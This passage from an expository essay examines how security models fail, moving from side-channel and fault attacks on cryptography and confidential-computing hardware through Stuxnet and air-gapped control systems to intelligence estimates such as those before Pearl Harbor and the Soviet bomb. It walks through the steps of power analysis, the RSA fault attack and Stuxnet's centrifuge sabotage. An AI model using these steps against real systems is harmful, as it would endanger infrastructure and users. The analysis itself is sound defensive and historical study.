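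Longer keys are a poor defence, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent. Random delays are not much better. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 measurements to break a device whose timings vary by 10 milliseconds. Adding delays that vary by a second would raise that to about 10 million, which he says is not usually considered an adequate margin.

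He recommends "blinding" the input instead. In the earlier RSA example, N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, and the message 4 encrypts to 31. Before decrypting, the computer picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies 31 by 2³, which leaves a remainder of 17. It raises 17 to the seventh power, gets 8, and divides by 2 to recover 4. The attacker knows that 31 went in but not that the computer worked on 17, so he cannot predict how long each step takes.

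### Power

A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, so its power use depends on the data it is handling. Kocher (1998) announced on a mailing list that he and his colleagues had tried to exploit this on many smart cards and that every one was vulnerable.

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), explain the method for DES. In its last round, DES uses 48 of the key's 56 bits, in eight groups of six. The attacker records the chip's power use during many encryptions and then works on one group at a time:

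1. He guesses the six bits. There are 64 possibilities.
2. From the guess and each ciphertext, he calculates what one particular bit inside the chip must have been.
3. He sorts the recordings into two piles, according to whether that bit was 0 or 1, and subtracts the average of one pile from the average of the other.
4. If the guess is right, a spike appears at the moment when the chip handled that bit. If it is wrong, he has sorted the recordings more or less at random and the difference is close to zero.

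An attacker needs at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses to find the eight six-bit groups of the key, and can find the other eight bits by trying all 256 possibilities. EFF's machine for finding DES keys had to search a space of 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys.

In one test, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation in the measurements. Averaging 1,000 recordings was enough to produce a clear spike. A refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 recordings for most smart cards. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400, and Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Encrypting three times with DES did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could find the outermost key first and then work inwards.

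Shielding and added noise raise the number of recordings the attacker needs but seldom remove the signal. Kocher and colleagues preferred systems that can tolerate some leakage, for example by hashing the key regularly so that the attacker can't combine measurements from different transactions. They blamed the problem partly on the division of labour. Cipher designers assumed a closed and reliable computer, and chip designers did not know that anyone was relying on that assumption.

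### One wrong signature

An attacker can also learn from a computer's mistakes. To sign a message with RSA, the owner of a key raises the message to the secret power d modulo N (keeping only the remainder after division by N). Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power e modulo N and seeing whether the message comes back. Most devices sign by doing the calculation once modulo p and once modulo q, the secret primes whose product is N, and then combining the results. This is about four times as fast as working modulo N directly.

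Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of a 1997 paper, show that an error in one of the two halves can reveal the key. Take N = 143, whose secret factors are 11 and 13, with e = 7 and the message 9:

1. The device should get 3 from the calculation modulo 11 and 9 from the one modulo 13. The only number below 143 that leaves both of these remainders is 113, the correct signature.
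2. An error changes the second result from 9 to 8. The device combines 3 and 8 and outputs 47.
3. The attacker raises 47 to the seventh power and divides by 143. The remainder is 31, when it should have been 9.
4. He subtracts 9 from 31 to get 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 143 is 11, a secret factor.

This works because the faulty signature is still correct modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13, so the difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 13. The kind of error doesn't matter. Computers can find greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits, so a 2,048-bit key is no safer against this attack than this one. In the original version, the attacker needed a correct signature as well as a faulty one, but Arjen Lenstra noticed that the message and one faulty signature were enough.

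Boneh and colleagues described their attacks as "currently theoretical" and thought the sensors in most smart cards probably made it too expensive to cause useful errors on purpose. They worried more about accidental errors, such as a processor bug or a rare glitch in a computer that issues certificates. Deliberate faults, such as the laser attack in ENISA's example, later became a standard part of smart-card testing.

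A simple defence is for the device to check its own signature before releasing it. In the example, the check would have failed because 31 is not 9. Designers who had never thought about faults had no reason to spend time on a check that a reliable computer would always pass.

### A gap in the proof for OAEP

Unlike the theorems discussed so far, which were true but didn't cover the attacks, the security proof for OAEP was incomplete. Plain RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which result matches. OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed in 1994, uses two hash functions to mix the message with random data before encrypting it. It became the industry standard for RSA, partly because people believed it had been proved secure in the full game described above.

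The recipe in such a proof has to answer the attacker's decryption requests without the private key. Bellare and Rogaway's recipe records what the attacker puts into the hash functions, on the grounds that anyone who builds a valid ciphertext must first have hashed the values that go into it. But Shoup pointed out that an attacker with the target ciphertext might alter it and so reuse values he never hashed himself. The proof therefore covered only an attacker who loses access to decryption before he sees the target. Shoup also showed that no proof of the usual kind could close the gap for OAEP in general.

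Shoup had not found an attack on RSA with OAEP, and he proved that it was secure when e = 3. *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) extended this to any e. The proof relies on a special property of RSA: recovering a large part of the encrypted data is essentially as hard as recovering all of it. Shoup remarked that the scheme had turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

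The repaired theorem also gives less assurance than the paper's title suggests. The program that the recipe produces takes at least as many steps as the attacker's uses of one hash function multiplied by his uses of the other. If he uses each 2⁶⁰ times, the program needs at least 2¹²⁰ steps. Cryptographers usually estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key directly takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. A slower method is consistent with the assumption that RSA is hard to break, so the theorem does not rule this attacker out. Both proofs also treat the hash functions as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

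### SSH

System administrators use SSH to log in to distant computers. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) identified a theoretical weakness in the protocol and proved that any one of several small changes would make it secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that could recover small pieces of encrypted text. The attack also worked on the obvious implementation of one of the variants that had been proved secure.

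Each SSH packet begins with an encrypted number that gives its length. The server must decrypt this number to know how much data to wait for, and it can check for tampering only after all the data has arrived. An attacker can take an encrypted block from an earlier message and send it as the start of a new packet. The server then reads part of the block's secret text as a length, and the attacker can work out that part from how much data the server accepts before reporting an error.

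OpenSSH, the most popular version of SSH, rejected implausible lengths, so the attack recovered 32 bits only once in 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) attempts. A blind guess would be right once in 4 billion. Another version of the attack recovered 14 bits once in 2¹⁴ attempts, which is no better than guessing, except that the attacker would know when he was right. Every attempt broke the connection, so the attack was most dangerous where a program kept reconnecting and sending the same password.

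Bellare and colleagues' model of decryption did not distinguish between kinds of error or account for the server using the decrypted text to decide how much data to read. According to *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele et al., 2016), no model of this kind of encryption at the time allowed the attacker to deliver a message in pieces. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) added this ability to the model and proved that another SSH encryption method was secure.

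The correction took longer to reach actual computers. OpenSSH's developers stopped attackers from counting the data, but attackers could still get similar information from the timing until the developers released another fix in August 2016. When Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015, they found about 131,000 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack, and 886,000 servers running a smaller program, Dropbear, vulnerable to a variant of it.

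### The dispute over provable security

Some mathematicians already thought cryptographers relied too much on such proofs. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, reviewed several well-known results and argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. The paper had circulated since 2004, and some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the Journal of Cryptology. The journal published it as a "position paper", with an *Editor's Note* (2007) explaining why.

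The computer scientist Oded Goldreich replied before the paper appeared, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He calls its claims "utterly wrong" and accuses it of philosophical errors and misconceptions about the research. He opens with an engineer's remark that one can build a cabin without foundations, but not a lasting building. Koblitz renewed the criticism in an article for mathematicians. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a hostile blog post, lists letters of reply from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk.

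Unlike Goldreich, the theorist Richard Lipton, one of the three discoverers of the RSA fault attack, thought Koblitz had made some serious points. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), he recalls a colleague who wanted to prove an operating system secure and had written a formula for "no leaks". Lipton showed him that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would have shown nothing about the system. The colleague was unembarrassed and said they would have to find another formula.

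Koblitz and Menezes's criticism is strongest when applied to definitions. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they argue that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack, and SSH is a clear example. But this is a better argument for improving the definitions than for giving up proofs. Because the 2002 model of SSH was written down, researchers could identify exactly what it had left out and add it. Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof because he could check the argument line by line. If the designers had relied on intuition in either case, researchers would have had much less to check and correct.

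### Spectre and Meltdown

Kocher's 1996 paper mentioned in passing that a computer's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, could make running times depend on secrets. In January 2018 several teams, including one with Kocher, showed that this problem affected most modern processors.

A fast processor predicts which work it will need, starts that work early, and cancels it if the prediction was wrong. The cancelled work doesn't change the program's results, but data it fetched may stay in the cache. An attacker can time later memory accesses to find out what is in the cache, and from that infer secrets the cancelled work handled.

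Meltdown used this to read the operating system's protected memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre made the processor guess wrongly, so that another program briefly ran steps it should not have. It affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Operating systems could block Meltdown by separating their memory more fully from that of other programs, though this slowed computers somewhat. Spectre had no single fix, because guessing ahead is one of the main reasons processors are fast.

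Intel said in its first public statement that the affected computers were "operating as designed". This was true in the same sense as the SSH proof. The processors followed the rules that programmers rely on, but those rules describe what ends up in registers and memory, not how long anything takes. Chip makers still had to deal with these attacks themselves, because the attacker only had to run a program on the same machine, which any customer of a shared cloud server can do. They issued updates and changed later designs.

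### Confidential computing

Cloud customers worry about both other customers and the company that runs the server. Intel and AMD therefore sell processors for "confidential computing", which encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip for main memory. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a remote customer can use to check which program is running and that the processor is genuine. These features are supposed to let customers rely much less on trust in the machine's owner.

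In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this protection, all of which used a small circuit board between the processor and its memory:

| Attack | What the board does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Behaves normally at start-up, then gives the processor encrypted data from the wrong place | about $50 |
| WireTap | Records encrypted traffic to an older type of memory | under $1,000 |
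| TEE.fail | Does the same for the newer type, DDR5 | under $1,000 |

None of these attacks breaks the cipher. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the connection can recognise a repeated value, and someone who controls it can put back an old value without the processor noticing. WireTap and TEE.fail used such repetitions to learn the secret number behind a signature, and from it calculated the key that signs attestations. EUCLEAK also calculated a signing key from such a number, but learned the number by timing.

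Intel's early chips of this kind changed the ciphertext each time data was written and could detect old data. The bookkeeping this required was slow and limited the protected memory to a few hundred megabytes, far too little for a large cloud server, so the makers left it out of later designs. When the attacks appeared, Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks like these were out of scope, meaning they had never claimed to prevent them.

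### When an exclusion is fair

Every product's security model has to exclude some attacks, and whether an exclusion is reasonable depends on where the product is used. The designer of a web server in a locked room can ignore power analysis, because an attacker who could attach a probe could do worse things more easily. She still has to consider timing attacks, because anyone on the network can measure how long the server takes to reply. The designer of a bank card has to consider both, because a thief will have physical access to the card.

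Makers of confidential-computing hardware have a fair case for leaving physical attacks out of their security model, at least for some attackers. Memory encryption still helps if a criminal takes over the cloud company's software from another country, and a large company can guard its buildings, search its staff and inspect its machines. The risk is covered if the maker tells customers clearly that physical protection is the cloud company's job and the company does that job.

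This defence is weaker when the customer bought the product to avoid trusting the cloud company. The company's technicians have physical access to the servers, as do the people who build and deliver them, and a government may be able to order the company to help. The exclusion therefore leaves out one of the main attackers the product was supposed to stop, and the customer may have learned about it only from a technical document, after reading advertisements that promised protection from the operator.

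An attack that needs a specialist laboratory is easier to ignore than one that needs a $50 board. On ENISA's scale for smart cards, even a $1,000 device would count as standard equipment. An exclusion based on what an attack used to cost needs the same regular review as the list of attacks on smart cards.

A cloud company's physical security cannot prevent the theft of attestation keys, because an attacker can buy his own server of the right type and extract its key at home. He can then sign statements that a customer's program is running safely on a genuine processor when it is running on an ordinary computer he controls. Chip makers can revoke a key once they know someone has stolen it, but until then the false statement passes every check a customer can make remotely.

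## Stuxnet and the isolation of industrial control systems

Operators of power stations, pipelines and factories have often excluded remote attackers from their threat models, whereas makers of confidential-computing chips exclude attackers with physical access. The operators kept their control computers off all outside networks, a separation called an air gap, and reasoned that nobody could attack a plant remotely without a connection to it.

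### What a programmable controller does

A programmable logic controller is a small, sturdy computer that runs machinery. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A controller on a water tank might read the level, compare it with a limit and close the inlet valve. Engineers write the program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and load it through a cable. They can then disconnect the computer, and the controller keeps running without it.

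Operators watch the plant on separate screens, which usually get their figures from the controller's memory. If the controller reports a false level, the screen shows it. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with a light that showed the signal sent to a valve instead of the valve's position.

According to Communications of the ACM, engineers developed most control systems before internet use was common. They kept the systems simple, designed them to work without outside connections, and often left out basic security features. Many controllers will therefore execute any correctly formed command, so their security depends on who can send one. Microsoft's *Mind the air gap* describes policy-makers who were drawn to physical separation because it seemed to offer complete protection.

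The argument that a plant without outside connections is safe from remote attack rests on at least three assumptions:

- no connection exists between the control system and any outside network;
- nothing else carries data across the gap;
- an outsider doesn't know enough about the plant to damage it, even if his code gets in.

Operators can check the wiring themselves, but checking what every visitor has on his laptop is harder, and they can only guess what an outsider knows. If their assumptions about all three are wrong, the remaining protection is the operators themselves, who should notice that something is wrong and shut the plant down.

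### Getting into Natanz

In the late 2000s Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz with centrifuges, tall rotors that spin uranium gas at about 1,000 turns a second. It had arranged them in groups of 164, called cascades. The control systems had no internet connection, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

Stuxnet, a malicious program that an antivirus company in Belarus reported in June 2010, seems to have got into the plant despite its isolation. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and legitimate access to its controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007. That version spread only when an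 engineer opened an infected project file for Siemens controllers. Versions from 2009 onwards could also copy themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks.

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, from February 2011, traces about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec thinks a removable drive probably carried the program on its last step, to a computer that engineers used only to program controllers. Symantec calls its reconstruction of the attack speculation, and nobody has published a record of the infection inside Natanz. But the contractors had to bring files into the plant for their work, so an air gap could not have kept out everything they carried.

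### Speed and pressure

Stuxnet altered a controller's program only if the equipment matched its target. For the speed attack, it looked for at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from two particular manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then watched for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running at 807 to 1,210 turns a second. After that, Symantec's analysis of the version for Finnish converters gives this sequence:

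1. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet told the motors to speed up to 1,410 turns a second.
2. It let the plant run normally for about 27 days.
3. For 50 minutes, it told the motors to slow to 2 turns a second and then return to 1,064, their normal speed.
4. It waited another 27 days and started again.

The stress in a spinning wall rises with the square of its speed, so 1,410 turns a second would produce about 1.76 times the normal stress, or (1,410/1,064)². Albright and colleagues put the limit for these aluminium rotors at 1,400 to 1,432 turns a second. The motors may not have reached that limit, because the code made them accelerate by only 0.3525 turns a second each second. A motor starting at 1,064 would get to about 1,381 in 15 minutes. The rotors might have broken anyway, because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds, and they had to pass through such speeds whenever they slowed down and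 sped up again.

The older version attacked the gas pressure instead. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that Iran had fitted each one with valves to cut it off from the others when it began to vibrate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that Stuxnet shut these valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Langner says these included all the centrifuges at both ends of the cascade, where the gas leaves. Gas kept flowing into the other 54, and the pressure rose. Exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure, but Langner thinks Stuxnet recalibrated the pressure sensors so that any reading counted as normal.

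Both attacks required detailed knowledge of the plant. Albright and colleagues report that even the IAEA, which inspected Natanz regularly, didn't know which frequency converters the plant used. Langner argues that the attackers must also have tested their code on a working cascade with uranium gas in it, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Schneier, in *More Stuxnet News*, quotes a New York Times report that Israel had run nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona site and that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli project.

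The assumption about outsiders' knowledge was therefore true of almost everyone, but probably not of the people who most wanted to stop the programme. Others could steal similar knowledge. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes a later program that searched manufacturers' computers for design documents that could help with attacks on industrial plants.

### What the operators saw

During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and repeated them to the operators' screens. Symantec says that it also played back normal speeds during the speed attack. But Langner says that in the speed attack Stuxnet merely suspended the plant's own program, which then stopped updating the controller's memory, so any screen connected to the controller would have kept showing the old speed. Either way, the operators would have seen nothing unusual.

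Engineers who suspected the controller would have had trouble confirming their suspicion, because the infected computer left out Stuxnet's additions when it displayed the controller's program. Symantec thinks the suspended code may have included the emergency shutdown routine, in which case operators who noticed the attack could not have used that routine.

Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again, unless they were wearing ear protection. The noise came directly from the machines, so Stuxnet could not falsify it.

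### About a thousand centrifuges

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, where the number installed had peaked at 8,692. Albright and colleagues report that up to 10 per cent broke in a normal year, which would be up to about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. The losses were therefore unusually high, and they occurred while Stuxnet was spreading in Iran.

It remains unproven that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge failures at Natanz. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the converters Stuxnet looked for, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the failures. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

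Estimates of the delay are even less certain. Langner puts it at two years. Albright and colleagues found that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher in the following months. Both could be right if output would have risen faster without Stuxnet, but nobody knows how much Iran would have produced. Langner adds that even destroying every running centrifuge would not have caused a longer delay, because in summer 2010 Iran had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in storage.

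### Eleven connections

Many other plants had network connections that attackers could have used instead of a USB stick. In May 2011 Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security told a U.S. House subcommittee that, in hundreds of security assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

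Companies worried about their connections may have been more likely to ask for an assessment, which would make the average too high. But if 300 randomly chosen assessments had found no separate network, then by the rule used earlier for reactor vessels, at most about 1 per cent of such companies would have one. Any bias would have to be very strong to hide a large number of isolated plants.

Byres (2013), in *The Air Gap*, explains that connections keep appearing because a plant needs software patches, new controller programs from consultants, improved recipes from the laboratory and remote help from suppliers. If the operator unplugs the network cable, staff bring the same files in on laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to supervise. Byres could not find an air gap in the major manufacturers' engineering guides. Siemens had recommended one in a security notice in 2011, but removed the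 advice a few months later.

Byres accepts that some simple devices are isolated, such as the thermostat in his house, and that reactor controls may be too. He had a commercial interest, since his employer, Belden, sold industrial firewalls. In his blog post *SCADA Air Gaps*, he clarified that he objected only to the belief that a plant could be truly isolated, not to firewalls or other equipment for restricting traffic.

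### What isolation is still good for

Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) replied to an earlier version of Byres's argument by saying that the most sensitive control systems still use real air gaps. For other plants, it recommended one-way gateways, in which a transmitter on the plant's side sends data to a receiver outside and there is no equipment to send anything back. The business can then see live production figures without giving an attacker a way in through that link, though staff still need another way to bring in updates. The writer worked for Waterfall, which sells such gateways.

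Stuxnet is evidence that isolation makes attacks harder. Its makers had to infect contractors, and they had to build every function into the program because they could not count on controlling it over the internet. Isolation also made the later versions easier to find, because they copied themselves widely to reach computers that the attackers could no longer infect directly. By September 2010 they were on about 100,000 machines. The older version spread much less, and although someone submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, nobody recognised it for about six years.

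Most of the well-documented attacks since then did not have to cross a gap:

- In December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had stolen passwords from the electricity companies' business networks and used them to log in to the control systems.
- In January 2024 some 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost their heating for almost two days. The security company Dragos found that attackers had sent commands to the heating controllers over the network, and thought they had probably entered through a router connected to the internet.
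- In December 2025 attackers got into about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the national response team, found that each had a remote-access device that anyone on the internet could reach and that asked only for a password. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity.

A real air gap would have blocked all these routes, but it would have been expensive, since companies that run dozens of unstaffed wind and solar farms depend on remote access. The Polish attack fits Langner's warning that later attackers would choose many similar, poorly protected sites over one difficult target.

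Attackers have continued to cross real air gaps, mostly to steal information. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools built for isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. In 2024 it described more such tools, which attackers had used against a European government organisation. Isolation probably keeps out most criminals and amateurs, but it helps less against foreign intelligence services, which have the resources to get in through contractors.

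### Zones, monitoring and physical limits

Langner calls separating networks good in itself "but not sufficient". IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for control systems, is also designed for the possibility that an attacker may get past the outer boundary. Under these standards, which developed from the American ISA-99 series, an operator divides the plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identifies the conduits, the paths that carry data between zones. A water company might put its office computers, operators' screens, controllers and safety equipment in four separate zones, and let the office computers receive readings from the controllers but not send them commands.

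The standards also recommend a separate zone for laptops and other equipment that people connect only temporarily. Stuxnet probably got in through such equipment. Several boundaries give much less protection than one would expect if the same contractor's laptop can connect on both sides of each. For each zone, the operator chooses one of four grades of protection, from the lowest, against accidental misuse, to the highest, against skilled attackers with large resources. As with smart cards, this requires judging what kind of attacker to expect.

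An operator who expects some attackers to get in also has to look for them inside. In 2025 the US energy regulator FERC approved a standard requiring companies that run important parts of the power grid to monitor traffic within their protected networks. Langner doubted in 2013 that such monitoring could detect sophisticated attacks. But his own laboratory found that a Siemens monitoring computer infected with Stuxnet sent unusual requests to the controllers every five seconds, which a specialist could not have missed. These requests would have helped reveal Stuxnet at Natanz only if the plant used this Siemens software and somebody was examining the traffic.

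Engineers can also fit physical limits that no software can change, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or a mechanical device that stops a turbine if it spins too fast. The maximum speed of the converters that Stuxnet attacked was a setting that the controller could change over the network, and Stuxnet raised it. In 2017 attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a key switch to prevent this, but someone had left the switches in the programming position.

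A mechanical limit works no matter how much money or knowledge an attacker has, as long as nobody can tamper with it. But engineers have to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. At Natanz, a limit on top speed would have prevented the 15-minute attack but not the 50-minute one, which damaged rotors by slowing them down.

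## Intelligence estimates of what an adversary can build

An operator who chooses a grade of protection for each zone of a plant has to guess how skilled and well equipped the attackers will be. Governments have to make the same guess about rival states, and employ intelligence services to improve it. These services often give a capability limit with a date, such as a claim that the rival cannot build a certain weapon before a certain year.

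### From partial signs to a date

Analysts seldom see a rival's weapon itself, so they rely on indirect signs such as shipments of ore, orders for unusual equipment, a new building with a very large power supply, or physicists who have stopped publishing. They list the steps needed to build the weapon, judge from these signs which step the rival has reached, and estimate how long the remaining steps should take. Their best figures for that time usually come from their own country's programme.

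This method fails if the rival takes another route. Suppose a country could build a weapon in four, six or nine years, depending on how it made the material. Analysts who know only the six-year route will estimate six years, but the country could have the weapon in four. Leaving out a route can only make the estimate too late, which understates what the rival can do.

### Seventy-five feet

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft dives before it rises to its running depth, so in shallow water it may stick in the mud. In November 1940, British aircraft torpedoed three Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto harbour. The US Navy then had to decide whether to put nets around its own ships at Pearl Harbor, where the water was about 45 feet deep.

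On 15 February 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet that a torpedo drop could be assumed to need at least 75 feet of water, and preferably 150 (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Stark gave the depth at Taranto as 84 to 90 feet and concluded that the shallow water at Pearl Harbor "limits the need" for anti-torpedo nets. He also had practical objections, because the harbour was crowded and the existing nets were expensive, heavy and slow to lay. Kimmel's reply, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), recommended waiting for a light net that sailors could lay quickly.

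On 13 June Stark's office withdrew the 75-foot minimum in a second letter, which it sent to the naval districts with a copy to Kimmel. *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1941) said that American and British torpedoes had sometimes dived much less than 75 feet, and that nobody could assume any particular depth of water made a ship safe. But it added that an attack in water 60 feet deep or more was "much more likely".

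The first letter assumed that torpedoes would not work in shallow water, and the second replaced this assumption with a judgement about how likely a shallow-water torpedo attack was. Neither letter ruled out a Japanese attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor, and neither covered bombs, which don't need deep water. All the test and combat evidence in the letters came from American and British torpedoes, although the likely attacker was Japan.

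Even the British evidence was incomplete. The June letter mentioned that several torpedoes at Taranto might have entered water only 66 to 72 feet deep, shallower than Stark's minimum. In July 1940 British aircraft had also torpedoed the French battleship Richelieu at Dakar, where the chart showed a depth of 42 feet. Stark's February letter described the nets around the Richelieu and the very shallow water there, but did not mention the attack.

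Stark's figure was nearly right for Japanese torpedoes when he wrote it. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015) reports that in the summer of 1941, even when Japanese pilots practised at 100 knots and 33 feet above the water, their torpedoes dived to about 66 feet. Engineers then added small fins, controlled by a gyroscope, that stopped a torpedo from rolling as it fell. Its rudders could then turn the nose up as soon as it entered the water. If the torpedo had rolled, they would have steered it sideways or even down.

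By early November most of the torpedoes were diving no more than about 33 feet. In the last trial, two of three worked and the third stuck in the mud. The final batch reached the fleet on 24 November, two days before it sailed. The British had used a different solution at Taranto, a wire that held up the torpedo's nose as it fell, so Americans who knew about the wire could have looked for it in Japan and found nothing.

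The Navy Court of Inquiry found that torpedoes had done by far the most damage to the ships, and classed the Japanese design as a secret weapon. It also found that the June letter had not changed the Navy's view on the need for nets. Secrecy explains why the Americans didn't know about the fins, but they didn't need to know about them to act on the June letter. The practical objections to heavy nets were still reasons to find another defence, but they weren't evidence that the ships were safe.

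### A Soviet bomb in 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, describe the American estimates before the test:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
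| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Steury points out that estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, CIA analysts repeated 1953 as the probable date.

In a June 1947 report, the analysts used American experience to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They thought the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit".

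In fact, the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. Counted from that date, the American timetable would have been almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew that a bomb was possible, but they also had poorer ore and a country damaged by war.

The analysts chose the wrong starting date largely because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys had found no high-grade ore there, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

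The analysts had indirect evidence. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Factories could use calcium this pure to make uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium the analysts believed it had, in stock and in the ground, in less than four years.

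The analysts trusted the geological figures and concluded that the Soviet programme was too large for its uranium supply. They could just as easily have concluded that their estimate of the supply was too low. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they may have been more comfortable with survey data than with reports from secret sources, even though wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

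A year later, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) therefore increased the number of bombs expected by 1955, to a maximum of 50 if the first was ready in 1950. It also moved the earliest date for the first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950, but gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The July 1949 estimate also depended on how the Soviet Union would make plutonium, which requires a reactor that uses heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. According to a State Department cover note, the agencies had proof of a large heavy-water programme but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviet Union used only heavy water, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note added that a graphite reactor could not be dismissed, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy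 Water Project* confirms that the plutonium for the first test came from one. Graphite was a familiar route, since American wartime reactors had used it, but the analysts had more evidence of the heavy-water route.

Until at least July 1950, analysts also assumed that spying had not helped the Soviet programme. According to the American codebreaking agency (AFSA, 1950), investigators identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on the design of the American bomb, only in August 1949. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a press report from November 1950, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The most probable date was wrong by nearly four years, so by his estimate spying explains at most about half of the error.

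The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". He was comparing the test with the estimate's earliest date, mid-1950, which was about ten months after the test. The committee's chairman replied by reading out the most likely date, 1953. Giving two dates was reasonable, because a defence planner needs both the earliest possible date and the most likely one. But the director could not fairly use the earliest date to defend the estimate, because his analysts had called it only "remotely possible".

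The government had not relied on the estimate alone. From 1947 the Air Force had been building a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, partly at the urging of officials who feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". On 3 September 1949 one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific, and laboratories traced the dust to a bomb. The system could not delay the Soviet programme, but it let the government learn within weeks of the test that the estimate was wrong.

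### An obsolete method in Iraq

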